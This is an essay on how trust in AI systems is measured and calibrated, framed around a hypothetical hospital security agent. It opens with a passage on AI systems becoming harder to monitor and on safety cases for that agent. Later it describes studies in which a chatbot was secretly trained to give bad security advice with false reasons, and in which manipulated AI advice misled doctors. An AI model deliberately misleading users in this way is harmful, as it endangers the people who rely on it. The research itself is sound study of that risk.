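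Some of this evidence may become harder to get. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

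A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Li and colleagues, tests are the main evidence in AI companies' safety cases, so anything that makes tests less reliable weakens the safety cases. The hospital can avoid part of this problem by basing its argument on limits outside the agent wherever possible. For example, its engineers can examine the control program, instead of testing the agent, to support the claim that the agent will never disconnect a listed dialysis machine.

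The engineers can test whether the agent will recognise ransomware designed to fool it, but only against attacks they have thought of. A safety case for letting the agent shut down the medication system on its own would have to claim that the agent will recognise such ransomware. A safety case for isolating laptops at night can omit that claim, because the hospital could recover from the worst outcome by morning.

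## What studies of trust in AI measure

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's agent tells the head of the security operations centre that a new screen design raised analysts' trust by 20 per cent. The vendor may have asked analysts whether they think the agent is reliable, asked whether they would let it work on the network unsupervised, or counted how often they followed its advice. Researchers call all three of these "trust", but they correspond to different parts of Mayer and colleagues' model, and one can rise while another falls.

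| What researchers record | Example for the hospital's agent | Part of the 1995 model |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the system | "The agent is dependable" | Perceived trustworthiness |
| Willingness to be vulnerable | "I would let the agent isolate computers even if I couldn't watch it" | Trust |
| Behaviour | The share of recommendations that analysts follow | Risk taking in the relationship, if following them is risky and voluntary |

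### Questions about beliefs

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is the twelve-statement checklist behind the dispute over distrust, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 to measure trust in automation. People rate statements such as "the system is dependable" from 1 to 7. That statement concerns perceived trustworthiness, so an analyst could give it a 7 and still refuse to give the agent access to the medication system. "I am confident in the AI" is closer to the attitude that Lee and See call trust.

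Researchers often reword the checklist for AI but rarely test whether the reworded version still works. Scharowski and colleagues tested it on 1,485 adults in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and one of the two systems failed. The failing car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown.

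The trust statements averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. The checklist can therefore distinguish a good system from a terrible one. Because the failures were so blatant, the experiment can't show whether the checklist would detect a drop in an agent's accuracy from 97 to 93 per cent.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data (−1 would make them perfect opposites). Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation, −0.70. They also tested how well statistical models fit the answers. A model with a single scale missed all three of their main standards for fit. A model with separate scales for trust and distrust met two of them but missed the third, with an error of 0.103 against a limit of 0.06.

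They advise researchers to average the seven trust statements and the five distrust statements separately, and never to combine them. They accept that the statements may form two groups only because of how they are worded. The advice is sound even then, because readers can combine two published averages later but can't recover them from a single score.

The trust score doesn't capture how risky the participants thought each system was. On a scale from 0 to 100, they put the risk of the faultless car at 39 and that of the faultless chatbot at 8, but their trust in the two differed by less than half a point. This fits the 1995 model, which separates trust from perceived risk. It also means that we can't tell from the trust score alone whether anyone would get into the car. The participants only watched videos, for a fee of £1.50, and had nothing to lose if either system failed.

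### Questions about willingness

Mayer and Davis measured willingness directly in a 14-month study, published in 1999, of a company that was changing how it appraised its employees. They asked employees, for example, whether they would let top management have complete control over their future in the company, and whether they would be comfortable giving management a task that was critical to them if they couldn't monitor its actions. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis had already used similar questions in a 1996 study of veterinary practices.

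These questions match the 1995 definition of trust. Mayer and Davis also asked separately about management's ability, benevolence and integrity. They could therefore show that trust rose under the new appraisal system and that better opinions of those three qualities accounted for the rise, which they could not have done with a single combined score.

Employees' answers to the willingness questions were only moderately consistent with each other, at about 0.6 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 0.7. One question asks whether the employee wishes she had a good way to keep an eye on management, and a yes counts against trust. An analyst who knows that attackers may tamper with the agent ought to want a way to keep an eye on it. Her low score would be accurate, but the hospital would be wrong to treat it as a problem.

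People can also say they would accept a risk without exposing themselves to it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that survey answers can't capture the critical situations in which people actually make themselves vulnerable.

### What people do

Economists use real money in the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. One player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the stranger then decides how much to return. Senders gave a little over $5 on average. Sending money is risk taking in the relationship, because the stranger can keep it all.

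But people also send money because they are generous. James Cox later ran a version in which the stranger couldn't return anything, and players still sent about $3.60, compared with about $6 in the ordinary game. So more than half of the money sent in the ordinary game probably didn't reflect trust. Researchers would need to change the game for an AI agent, which has no use for money. They could give an analyst $10 and let her stake any part of it on the agent's verdict being right.

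Studies of AI more often record whether people follow advice. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that measured how often people's decisions agreed with the AI's advice and how often people switched to it. Suppose an analyst judges 100 alerts before she sees an agent's verdicts. Her judgments match the agent's on 90 alerts, and she switches to its verdict on 4 of the other 10. Her final agreement is 94 per cent, but she switched in only 40 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed. The agreement figure makes her look far more trusting because it mostly counts alerts that she would have judged the same way without the agent.

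Time pressure can change these figures while trust stays the same. Suppose an analyst has time to check 32 recommendations a night and rejects one in eight of those she checks. On a night with 32 recommendations, she rejects 4 and accepts 87.5 per cent. On a night with 100, she still rejects 4 of the 32 she checks but has to accept the other 68 unchecked, so she accepts 96 per cent overall. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates might think her trust had grown.

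Lack of choice has a similar effect. If the hospital removes its old detection software, leaving the agent as the only source of verdicts, analysts will follow it almost every time, whatever they think of it.

Behaviour is more informative about trust when everyone's circumstances are the same. Baltes and colleagues cite an argument that it can be a good proxy for trust when researchers compare two ways of presenting advice. The vendor's 20 per cent would be informative if the vendor had assigned analysts at random to the old and new screens and kept their workloads equal. It would then show that the new screen makes analysts follow the agent more often, but that is an improvement only if the agent is right in those extra cases.

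### When accepting code counts as trust

Coding assistants make it especially easy for software engineers to confuse trust with behaviour, because the assistants automatically record which suggestions programmers accept. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers published in leading software-engineering conferences and journals between 2022 and 2024, and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Only three of the 58 defined trust, and only one used an established model of it.

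They also compared small samples of papers from different disciplines, drawn from highly ranked Google Scholar results. Only one of 13 software-engineering papers cited Mayer and colleagues' definition and built on a related model. In information systems, all but four of about two dozen papers built on an existing model of trust.

Baltes and colleagues object most strongly to researchers who treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust. They don't count how many papers do this, but they note that employees of companies with a commercial interest in adoption, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, co-wrote some of the work they criticise. A company that sells a coding assistant would like more people to accept its suggestions, but calling this "increased trust" makes it sound like a benefit to the programmer.

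A programmer may accept an assistant's code despite her doubts because she expects automated tests or a colleague's review to catch errors. Baltes and colleagues call this "trust laundering", where confidence in the checks replaces confidence in the assistant. She may also have little to lose, since security flaws in the code may not appear for months, when other people will have to fix them and she may have left the company. Under the 1995 model, accepting the code is hardly a risk for her, so it is little evidence of her trust.

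The same could happen in the hospital. If the day shift reviews every isolation, a night analyst may approve doubtful ones because she trusts her colleagues to reverse them. Nurses on the ward would have to cope with any mistaken isolations until morning.

Baltes and colleagues suggest treating acceptance rates as information about past outcomes, which can change a programmer's view of the assistant's ability. They cite a study in which a dashboard showing programmers their own acceptance rates helped them adjust their expectations of what the assistant could do.

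### How little of the research concerns security

Benk and colleagues collected 1,156 empirical articles on trust in AI from 2000 to 2023 and sorted them into 17 research domains. Computer science, human-computer interaction and human-robot interaction together account for 43 per cent of the articles. Healthcare has 69 articles, marketing 21 and tourism 8. Cybersecurity is not one of the domains, though the computer science articles may include some security studies. A separate tally from 2025 lists 508 entries by type of AI, one of them under cybersecurity. It also lists studies by industry, with 12 under security and risk and 93 under retail and e-commerce.

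Findings from other fields may not carry over to AI security, where an attacker can exploit an analyst's trust in a security agent. One study that Benk and colleagues describe measured trust in a system that recommends spa resorts, partly by asking whether people trusted the information it gave them. A bad recommendation could spoil a holiday, but no attacker was trying to exploit the guests' trust.

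Benk and colleagues also examined 128 of the most cited articles in detail. Of these, 56 applied no theoretical model of trust, 74 used standard questionnaires, and 35 used at least some questions the researchers had written themselves. Jian and colleagues' checklist was the most common instrument, but only 17 articles used it, and the rest drew on a wide range of sources. Among reviews of narrower fields, *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) found inconsistent definitions and measures across 40 articles, and *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance* (Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral, 2026) reports similar inconsistency.

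For a security team, the most serious gap may be that 88 of the 128 articles measured trust only once. A single measurement can't show whether analysts become more careful after an attack, or how many months without an attack pass before they stop checking.

### What a survey of 47 countries can say about one agent

The best-known surveys cover AI in general. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG (*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, 2025). They define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to an AI system, for instance by relying on its output or giving it information, because one expects it to work well. This is close to Rousseau's definition and fits the 1995 model's definition of trust.

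They found that 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, while 66 per cent used it regularly. So at least 20 per cent used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, which is another reason not to infer trust from use.

The survey is useful for comparing countries. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence*, for example, combines it with the World Values Survey to examine how trust in other people relates to trust in AI across 38 countries. The survey is much less useful for judging a single system, because "AI" covers chatbots, film recommendations and software that can disconnect a dialysis machine, and a person could reasonably trust some of these and refuse to depend on others.

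For the hospital, a general willingness to trust AI is much like the propensity to trust in the 1995 model. It may suggest how new analysts will approach the agent before they have any experience with it, or how patients will react when they hear about it. But if a bad update halved the agent's accuracy, the national figure would stay the same, and an analyst's answer to a question about "AI" might too.

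### What a security team would need to measure

The hospital should start by naming the trustee and the task. If asked "Do you trust the agent?", one analyst may think about how it ranks alerts and another about the vendor's honesty. "Would you let the agent isolate office laptops tonight without approval?" is harder to misread. The hospital should ask separately what analysts believe about the agent's error rate, because an analyst who thinks the agent is accurate but won't depend on it needs a different response from one who thinks it is inaccurate.

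Logs should then record what the analysts did, how busy they were, whether they had a real alternative, and whether each recommendation was right. Suppose two analysts each receive 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and each accepts 90. One accepts only the 90 right ones, while the other accepts 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are identical, but the second analyst is no better than chance at spotting the agent's mistakes.

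Real mistakes may be too rare to measure this, so the hospital could plant some mistaken recommendations. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect. The head of the centre could tell her analysts that planted recommendations will appear, but not which ones, and the control program could block any they approved. Some of the planted recommendations should imitate an attacker's work, with a convincing explanation and an urgent deadline.

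The hospital needs a fair number of planted cases to estimate how often analysts catch them. If one analyst catches 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent. If eight analysts together catch 112 of 160, the team's rate is also 70 per cent, but the plausible range narrows to about 63 to 77 per cent. The hospital should therefore be slow to judge individuals on these results. It should also repeat the exercise after updates and incidents.

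Combining these measures would help the head of the centre choose a remedy. Suppose the analysts catch 70 per cent of planted errors on quiet nights and 40 per cent on busy ones, though their opinion of the agent is the same on both. She should put another analyst on the busy shifts, or have the agent send fewer recommendations that need an answer before morning, since lecturing the analysts about overtrust would achieve little.

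## Whether people trust AI systems as much as the systems deserve

People's trust in an AI system is calibrated if it rises and falls with how well the system does the task. If the system is always right, we can't tell from people's behaviour whether their trust is calibrated, because an analyst who accepts all advice acts the same as one who accepts only correct advice. Several researchers have therefore deliberately given people bad AI advice without telling them it was bad.

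### Setting up a laptop with a compromised chatbot

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up at home, along with a chatbot to advise them on security. Using a working copy of Windows, the participants chose a password, configured a firewall and antivirus software, decided whether to encrypt the drive, and set how soon the screen would lock. They thought they were testing how useful the chatbot was.

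For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model that gave mostly sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice and false reasons for it. They varied the order of the tasks, so different people got bad advice on different ones. No participants reported suspecting the switch. Eight followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none.

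After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were. Lit and colleagues then classified most of the ratings as either trust or distrust. The results for the bad advice are below.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
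| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

People mostly doubted advice that conflicted with something they already understood. They didn't need to know how encryption works to see why a thief shouldn't be able to read a company's files. Running two antivirus programs sounds sensible, although the programs can interfere with each other. One participant who had heard that she should run only one rejected the advice to run two. Passwords were an exception, because they are familiar, but several people created weak ones after the chatbot told them that long passwords were outdated. Lit and colleagues suggest that people who are used to every website having its own password rules may have taken this for another rule.

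Participants also treated accurate directions as a sign of good advice. One man's trust rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 on the task where the chatbot told him to turn off the screen lock, apparently because it had correctly told him where to find the setting. Another participant lost all trust in the chatbot after looking for the firewall settings in the wrong program. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, both took the chatbot's ability in one domain, knowledge of Windows menus, as evidence of its ability in another, security advice.

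Distrust often made no difference to what people did. One woman had little confidence in the instructions for opening firewall ports, but followed them because she had never configured a firewall. Another participant asked the chatbot to justify its advice, got no good reason, and still made a password from the names of a person and a pet. Both relied on the advice without trusting it, and a warning that only made them more suspicious wouldn't have given them an alternative.

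It is harder to say how common this was. Lit and colleagues write that participants used the bad advice to complete 16 of the 30 tasks. But if eight people followed all of it and four followed some, the number must be at least 20. They also sorted the middle ratings into trust and distrust partly by whether the person had followed the advice, so the trust figures depend partly on behaviour.

An experiment with 15 people can show that a compromised chatbot is able to mislead users, but not how often it would. Twelve of the 15 (80 per cent) followed at least some bad advice, but the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 96 per cent. Only about six people received bad advice on any one task. No group got the same bad advice from a printed manual, so we can't tell how much the chatbot's conversational manner contributed.

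The set-up probably encouraged people to comply. They couldn't look anything up online, and the written instructions told them to base their choices on the chatbot's advice. Lit and colleagues reply that employees whose company gives them a chatbot are under similar pressure. That is a fair point about the instructions, but most employees could also search the web or phone a colleague.

### Analysts who checked an AI system's reports

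*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes people who were much less easily led. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for about 14 months and built an AI agent they called the Companion. When an alert came in, the agent looked up the suspicious addresses, identified the computer and its owner, and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It could read the centre's systems but not change them. An analyst then had to close the alert with his own report, for which he was responsible.

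Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. They put at least some of its text into their final reports for 98 alerts (91 per cent), but agreed with its verdict on only 72 (67 per cent). They kept its recommendation on 74 (69 per cent) and deleted its proposed action on the other 34.

Many of these changes came from local knowledge. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of connection that looks suspicious on most networks. University students often set up such connections for their own projects, but no database available to the agent recorded this.

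The analysts also caught real mistakes by the agent. In one case it named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its searches, and an analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. In another, an alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background reading, and the agent reported the malware as if it had been found on the computer.

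These corrections are encouraging, but almost all of them made the agent's verdict less serious. On seven alerts, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of the seven a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgement. Analysts made a verdict more serious only twice, both times from uncertain to malicious. The agent called 38 alerts benign, and the published counts imply that the analysts closed all of them as benign.

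Analysts never overturned a verdict of "benign", which is the verdict an attacker who had compromised such an agent would want. The agent may have been right all 38 times, but nobody knows, because no independent analyst redid the work and the researchers planted no errors. The study therefore shows that experienced analysts don't simply copy an agent's conclusions, but not that they would notice an attack the agent had dismissed.

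Any of several differences between the two studies could explain why the analysts were more careful. Lit and colleagues' participants got advice designed to mislead them, while the analysts got work with occasional unintended mistakes. The analysts also knew more, could look things up, could see screenshots of the agent's evidence and had to sign the report. Their managers had not officially approved the agent, so the analysts used it at their own risk. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

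### How far expertise protects people

Specific knowledge helped some of Lit and colleagues' participants. Better evidence on expertise comes from medicine, where researchers have compared beginners and specialists on the same task.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly was as follows:

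| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. The figures include no ratings made without a suggestion, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the AI product was simulated, so the figures may not hold for a real one.

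Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

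*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. These averages cover all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. The loss may have been larger still among doctors who read the recommendations, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

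The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice led doctors to worse decisions than no advice would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were on their own.

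The closest evidence to an attack on the hospital's agent comes from a 2026 preprint that Hudes describes in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*. In the study, 225 doctors read neurocritical-care cases with AI advice attached. When the researchers had manipulated the advice to favour a harmful choice, doctors made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they hadn't. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and doctors reading a case on paper can't examine the patient or ask a colleague. Even so, the result is a serious warning against relying on professionals to notice when someone has manipulated an AI system to cause harm.

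Programmers face a similar problem, since code with a security flaw often runs normally. In 2022 Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their requests produced fewer flaws, although they may also have been better programmers.

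Later experiments found less harm. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than the others. Owura Asare and colleagues (2024) tested GitHub's Copilot with 25 participants. Those with access to Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder problems, but access made no difference on the easier one. So AI help doesn't always make code less secure, and the effect seems to depend on the task and the tool.

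All three experiments used assistants much weaker than those of 2026. As assistants improve, the average program may become safer while programmers become worse at judging its safety, because they read less of the code. Only Perry and colleagues' comparison of people's confidence with the actual security of their code is direct evidence about calibration. A software company could cheaply repeat this comparison by asking programmers to predict how many flaws a reviewer will find in their code.

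Experience therefore reduces overtrust but doesn't eliminate it. If the hospital's agent wrongly classifies an attack as harmless, a senior analyst will probably catch the mistake more often than a trainee would. The head of the centre still shouldn't count on the senior analyst to catch every mistake, particularly if the agent has been right all month.

### Official approval and automation bias in the military

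Banstola and colleagues suggest that their analysts were cautious partly because the agent was not an official tool, and they wonder what would happen if managers approved it. The idea fits Lit and colleagues' experiment, in which the imaginary employer had supplied the chatbot. An analyst who misses an attack while relying on an unofficial tool has nobody else to blame, but one who relied on an approved tool can say he followed procedure. In *On the Establishment of Trust*, a conceptual review without new data, Lipps and Sinthungu similarly argue that people often rely on AI because their organisation expects it and not because they believe it is reliable.

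In a national security experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. How they used the advice depended partly on whether the researchers had described its source as highly competent or as tested. Officials who approve an AI agent tell analysts much the same thing about it.

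Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of the hospital's analysts, a one-hour introduction to the agent could make them less careful than no introduction. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for wrong answers, so officers who identify aircraft for a living might behave differently.

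Evidence from combat is rarer and harder to interpret. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The crews also had only moments to decide and believed that a missile might be about to hit them, so overtrust was one cause among several. Telling crews to trust the system less would not have been a complete remedy, because a crew that hesitated over a real missile could have died.

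The hospital could fairly easily test whether official approval makes its analysts less careful. Before the agent goes into full use, the head of the centre could describe it to half the analysts as an approved product and to the other half as a trial version, then compare how many planted errors each half catches. If the trial group catches more, she should be careful about how she announces the approval.

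### Good output that people ignored

Analysts trusted Banstola and colleagues' agent too little when it originally reported its findings as text, for example that a reputation service had flagged an address. The text was correct, but the analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. In more than four weeks, they closed only three alerts with the agent's help.

The researchers then made the agent attach a screenshot of the page behind each search. The model could produce only text, so analysts knew that it couldn't have faked the screenshots. Over the next nine weeks, the analysts used the agent on 105 more alerts and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90 per cent of their reports. The proportion of wording that the typical report shared with the agent's draft rose from about half, which is roughly what two separate accounts of the same incident would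 share, to 96.7 per cent.

The agent was no more accurate after the change than before, so by Lee and See's standard the analysts had undertrusted it. Their caution was still reasonable, because a language model can write a false search result as fluently as a true one, and the analysts had no quick way to tell them apart. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. These analysts instead rejected what they couldn't check, perhaps because they had to put their names on the report.

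We can't be sure how much of the increase the screenshots caused, because there were only three alerts before the change and no comparison group. The analysts were also getting used to the agent, and some were writing their own instructions for it. Still, refusing to use the agent probably slowed analysts down. The three who used it most estimated that it saved them about 30 to 50 per cent of their time on each alert, although nobody had timed their work without it.

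Doctors have also gained little from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 American doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use a language model scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. If the doctors with access had adopted its answers more often, they would probably have done much better.

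Undertrust is a plausible explanation, but the doctors may also not have known how to question the model well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions newer work in which doctors seem to benefit more when they have training or when the AI is part of a collaborative routine. A general dislike of AI seems a less likely explanation by 2026. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, describes a randomised study in which doctors adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI system or a human specialist had written them.

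The same profession has therefore ignored good advice in one trial and followed bad advice in others. Lipps and Sinthungu see overtrust and undertrust as the same problem: people lack useful signs of when a system is competent. If they are right, a campaign to raise or lower trust in general would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

### Better judgement or just more trust

A change that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, has raised their trust without improving their judgement. Many studies can't rule this out because they don't report separately how people responded to right and wrong advice.

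*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways for an AI system to explain its verdicts on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. The styles were a bar showing the system's confidence, a short written reason, a statement of what would have changed the verdict, and the confidence bar with a written reason available on request.

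| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Trust score (0–100) | Mental workload (0–100) | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 54.2 | 37.5 | 18.4 |
| Written reason | 71% | 62.7 | 42.1 | 16.7 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 71.4 | 58.3 | 21.2 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 77.9 | 49.6 | 19.1 |

Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire and shows only that people trusted the system more with the hybrid. The rise in correct decisions is better evidence of calibration, but Rajhans doesn't report how often the system was right. If it was right on 85 of every 100 alerts, someone who accepted every verdict would catch none of its errors and still score 85 per cent, which is higher than people scored with the hybrid.

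Participants also changed their first judgement more often with the hybrid (23 per cent) than with the confidence bar (12 per cent). This too could mean either careful thought or deference. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, and calls the findings preliminary because the sample was small. Of the four styles, the statement of what would change the verdict, much like the one Lumbroso proposes, seems the most promising against an attacker. However, it was also the slowest and most tiring, which is a drawback at busy times.

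*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on AI without making their joint decisions more accurate, particularly when the AI was wrong. It also cites evidence that overreliance is reduced by "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People find this less pleasant to use. The hospital could have analysts enter their own verdict on one alert in ten before they see the agent's. This would keep them in practice, though it would be too slow during a ransomware outbreak.

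The strongest evidence of an improvement comes from a follow-up to Qazi and colleagues' trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on medical tests and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

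More trust in everything would hardly have raised scores when half the recommendations were wrong, but more suspicion of everything could have. Suppose the traffic light raises doctors' scores by 20 points when the advice is wrong, and lowers them by 5 points when it is right because they doubt good advice. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, the average change in points is

20e − 5(1 − e).

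When half the advice is wrong, the doctors gain 7.5 points, close to the actual result. When 5 per cent is wrong, they lose 3.75. With these invented figures, the light helps only if more than a fifth of the advice is wrong. The trial's published summary gives only one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors became more discerning or just more sceptical.

The hospital's agent is wrong far less often than that, at 0.2 per cent of the time, so the same light would be worth having only if accepting a wrong verdict did about 125 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That probably isn't true for office laptops, but it easily could be for the medication system. The head of the centre could therefore show the warning only for the systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

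An attacker who disguises malware well enough to fool the agent may also fool the three other models behind the warning, and the light would then turn green. A screenshot from an independent database would still show what the database contained, but it can't show that the agent searched for the right thing. When Banstola and colleagues' agent mistook background reading for evidence, it looked up the malware in a real database, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine. The analyst also had to notice that nothing connected the malware to the computer.
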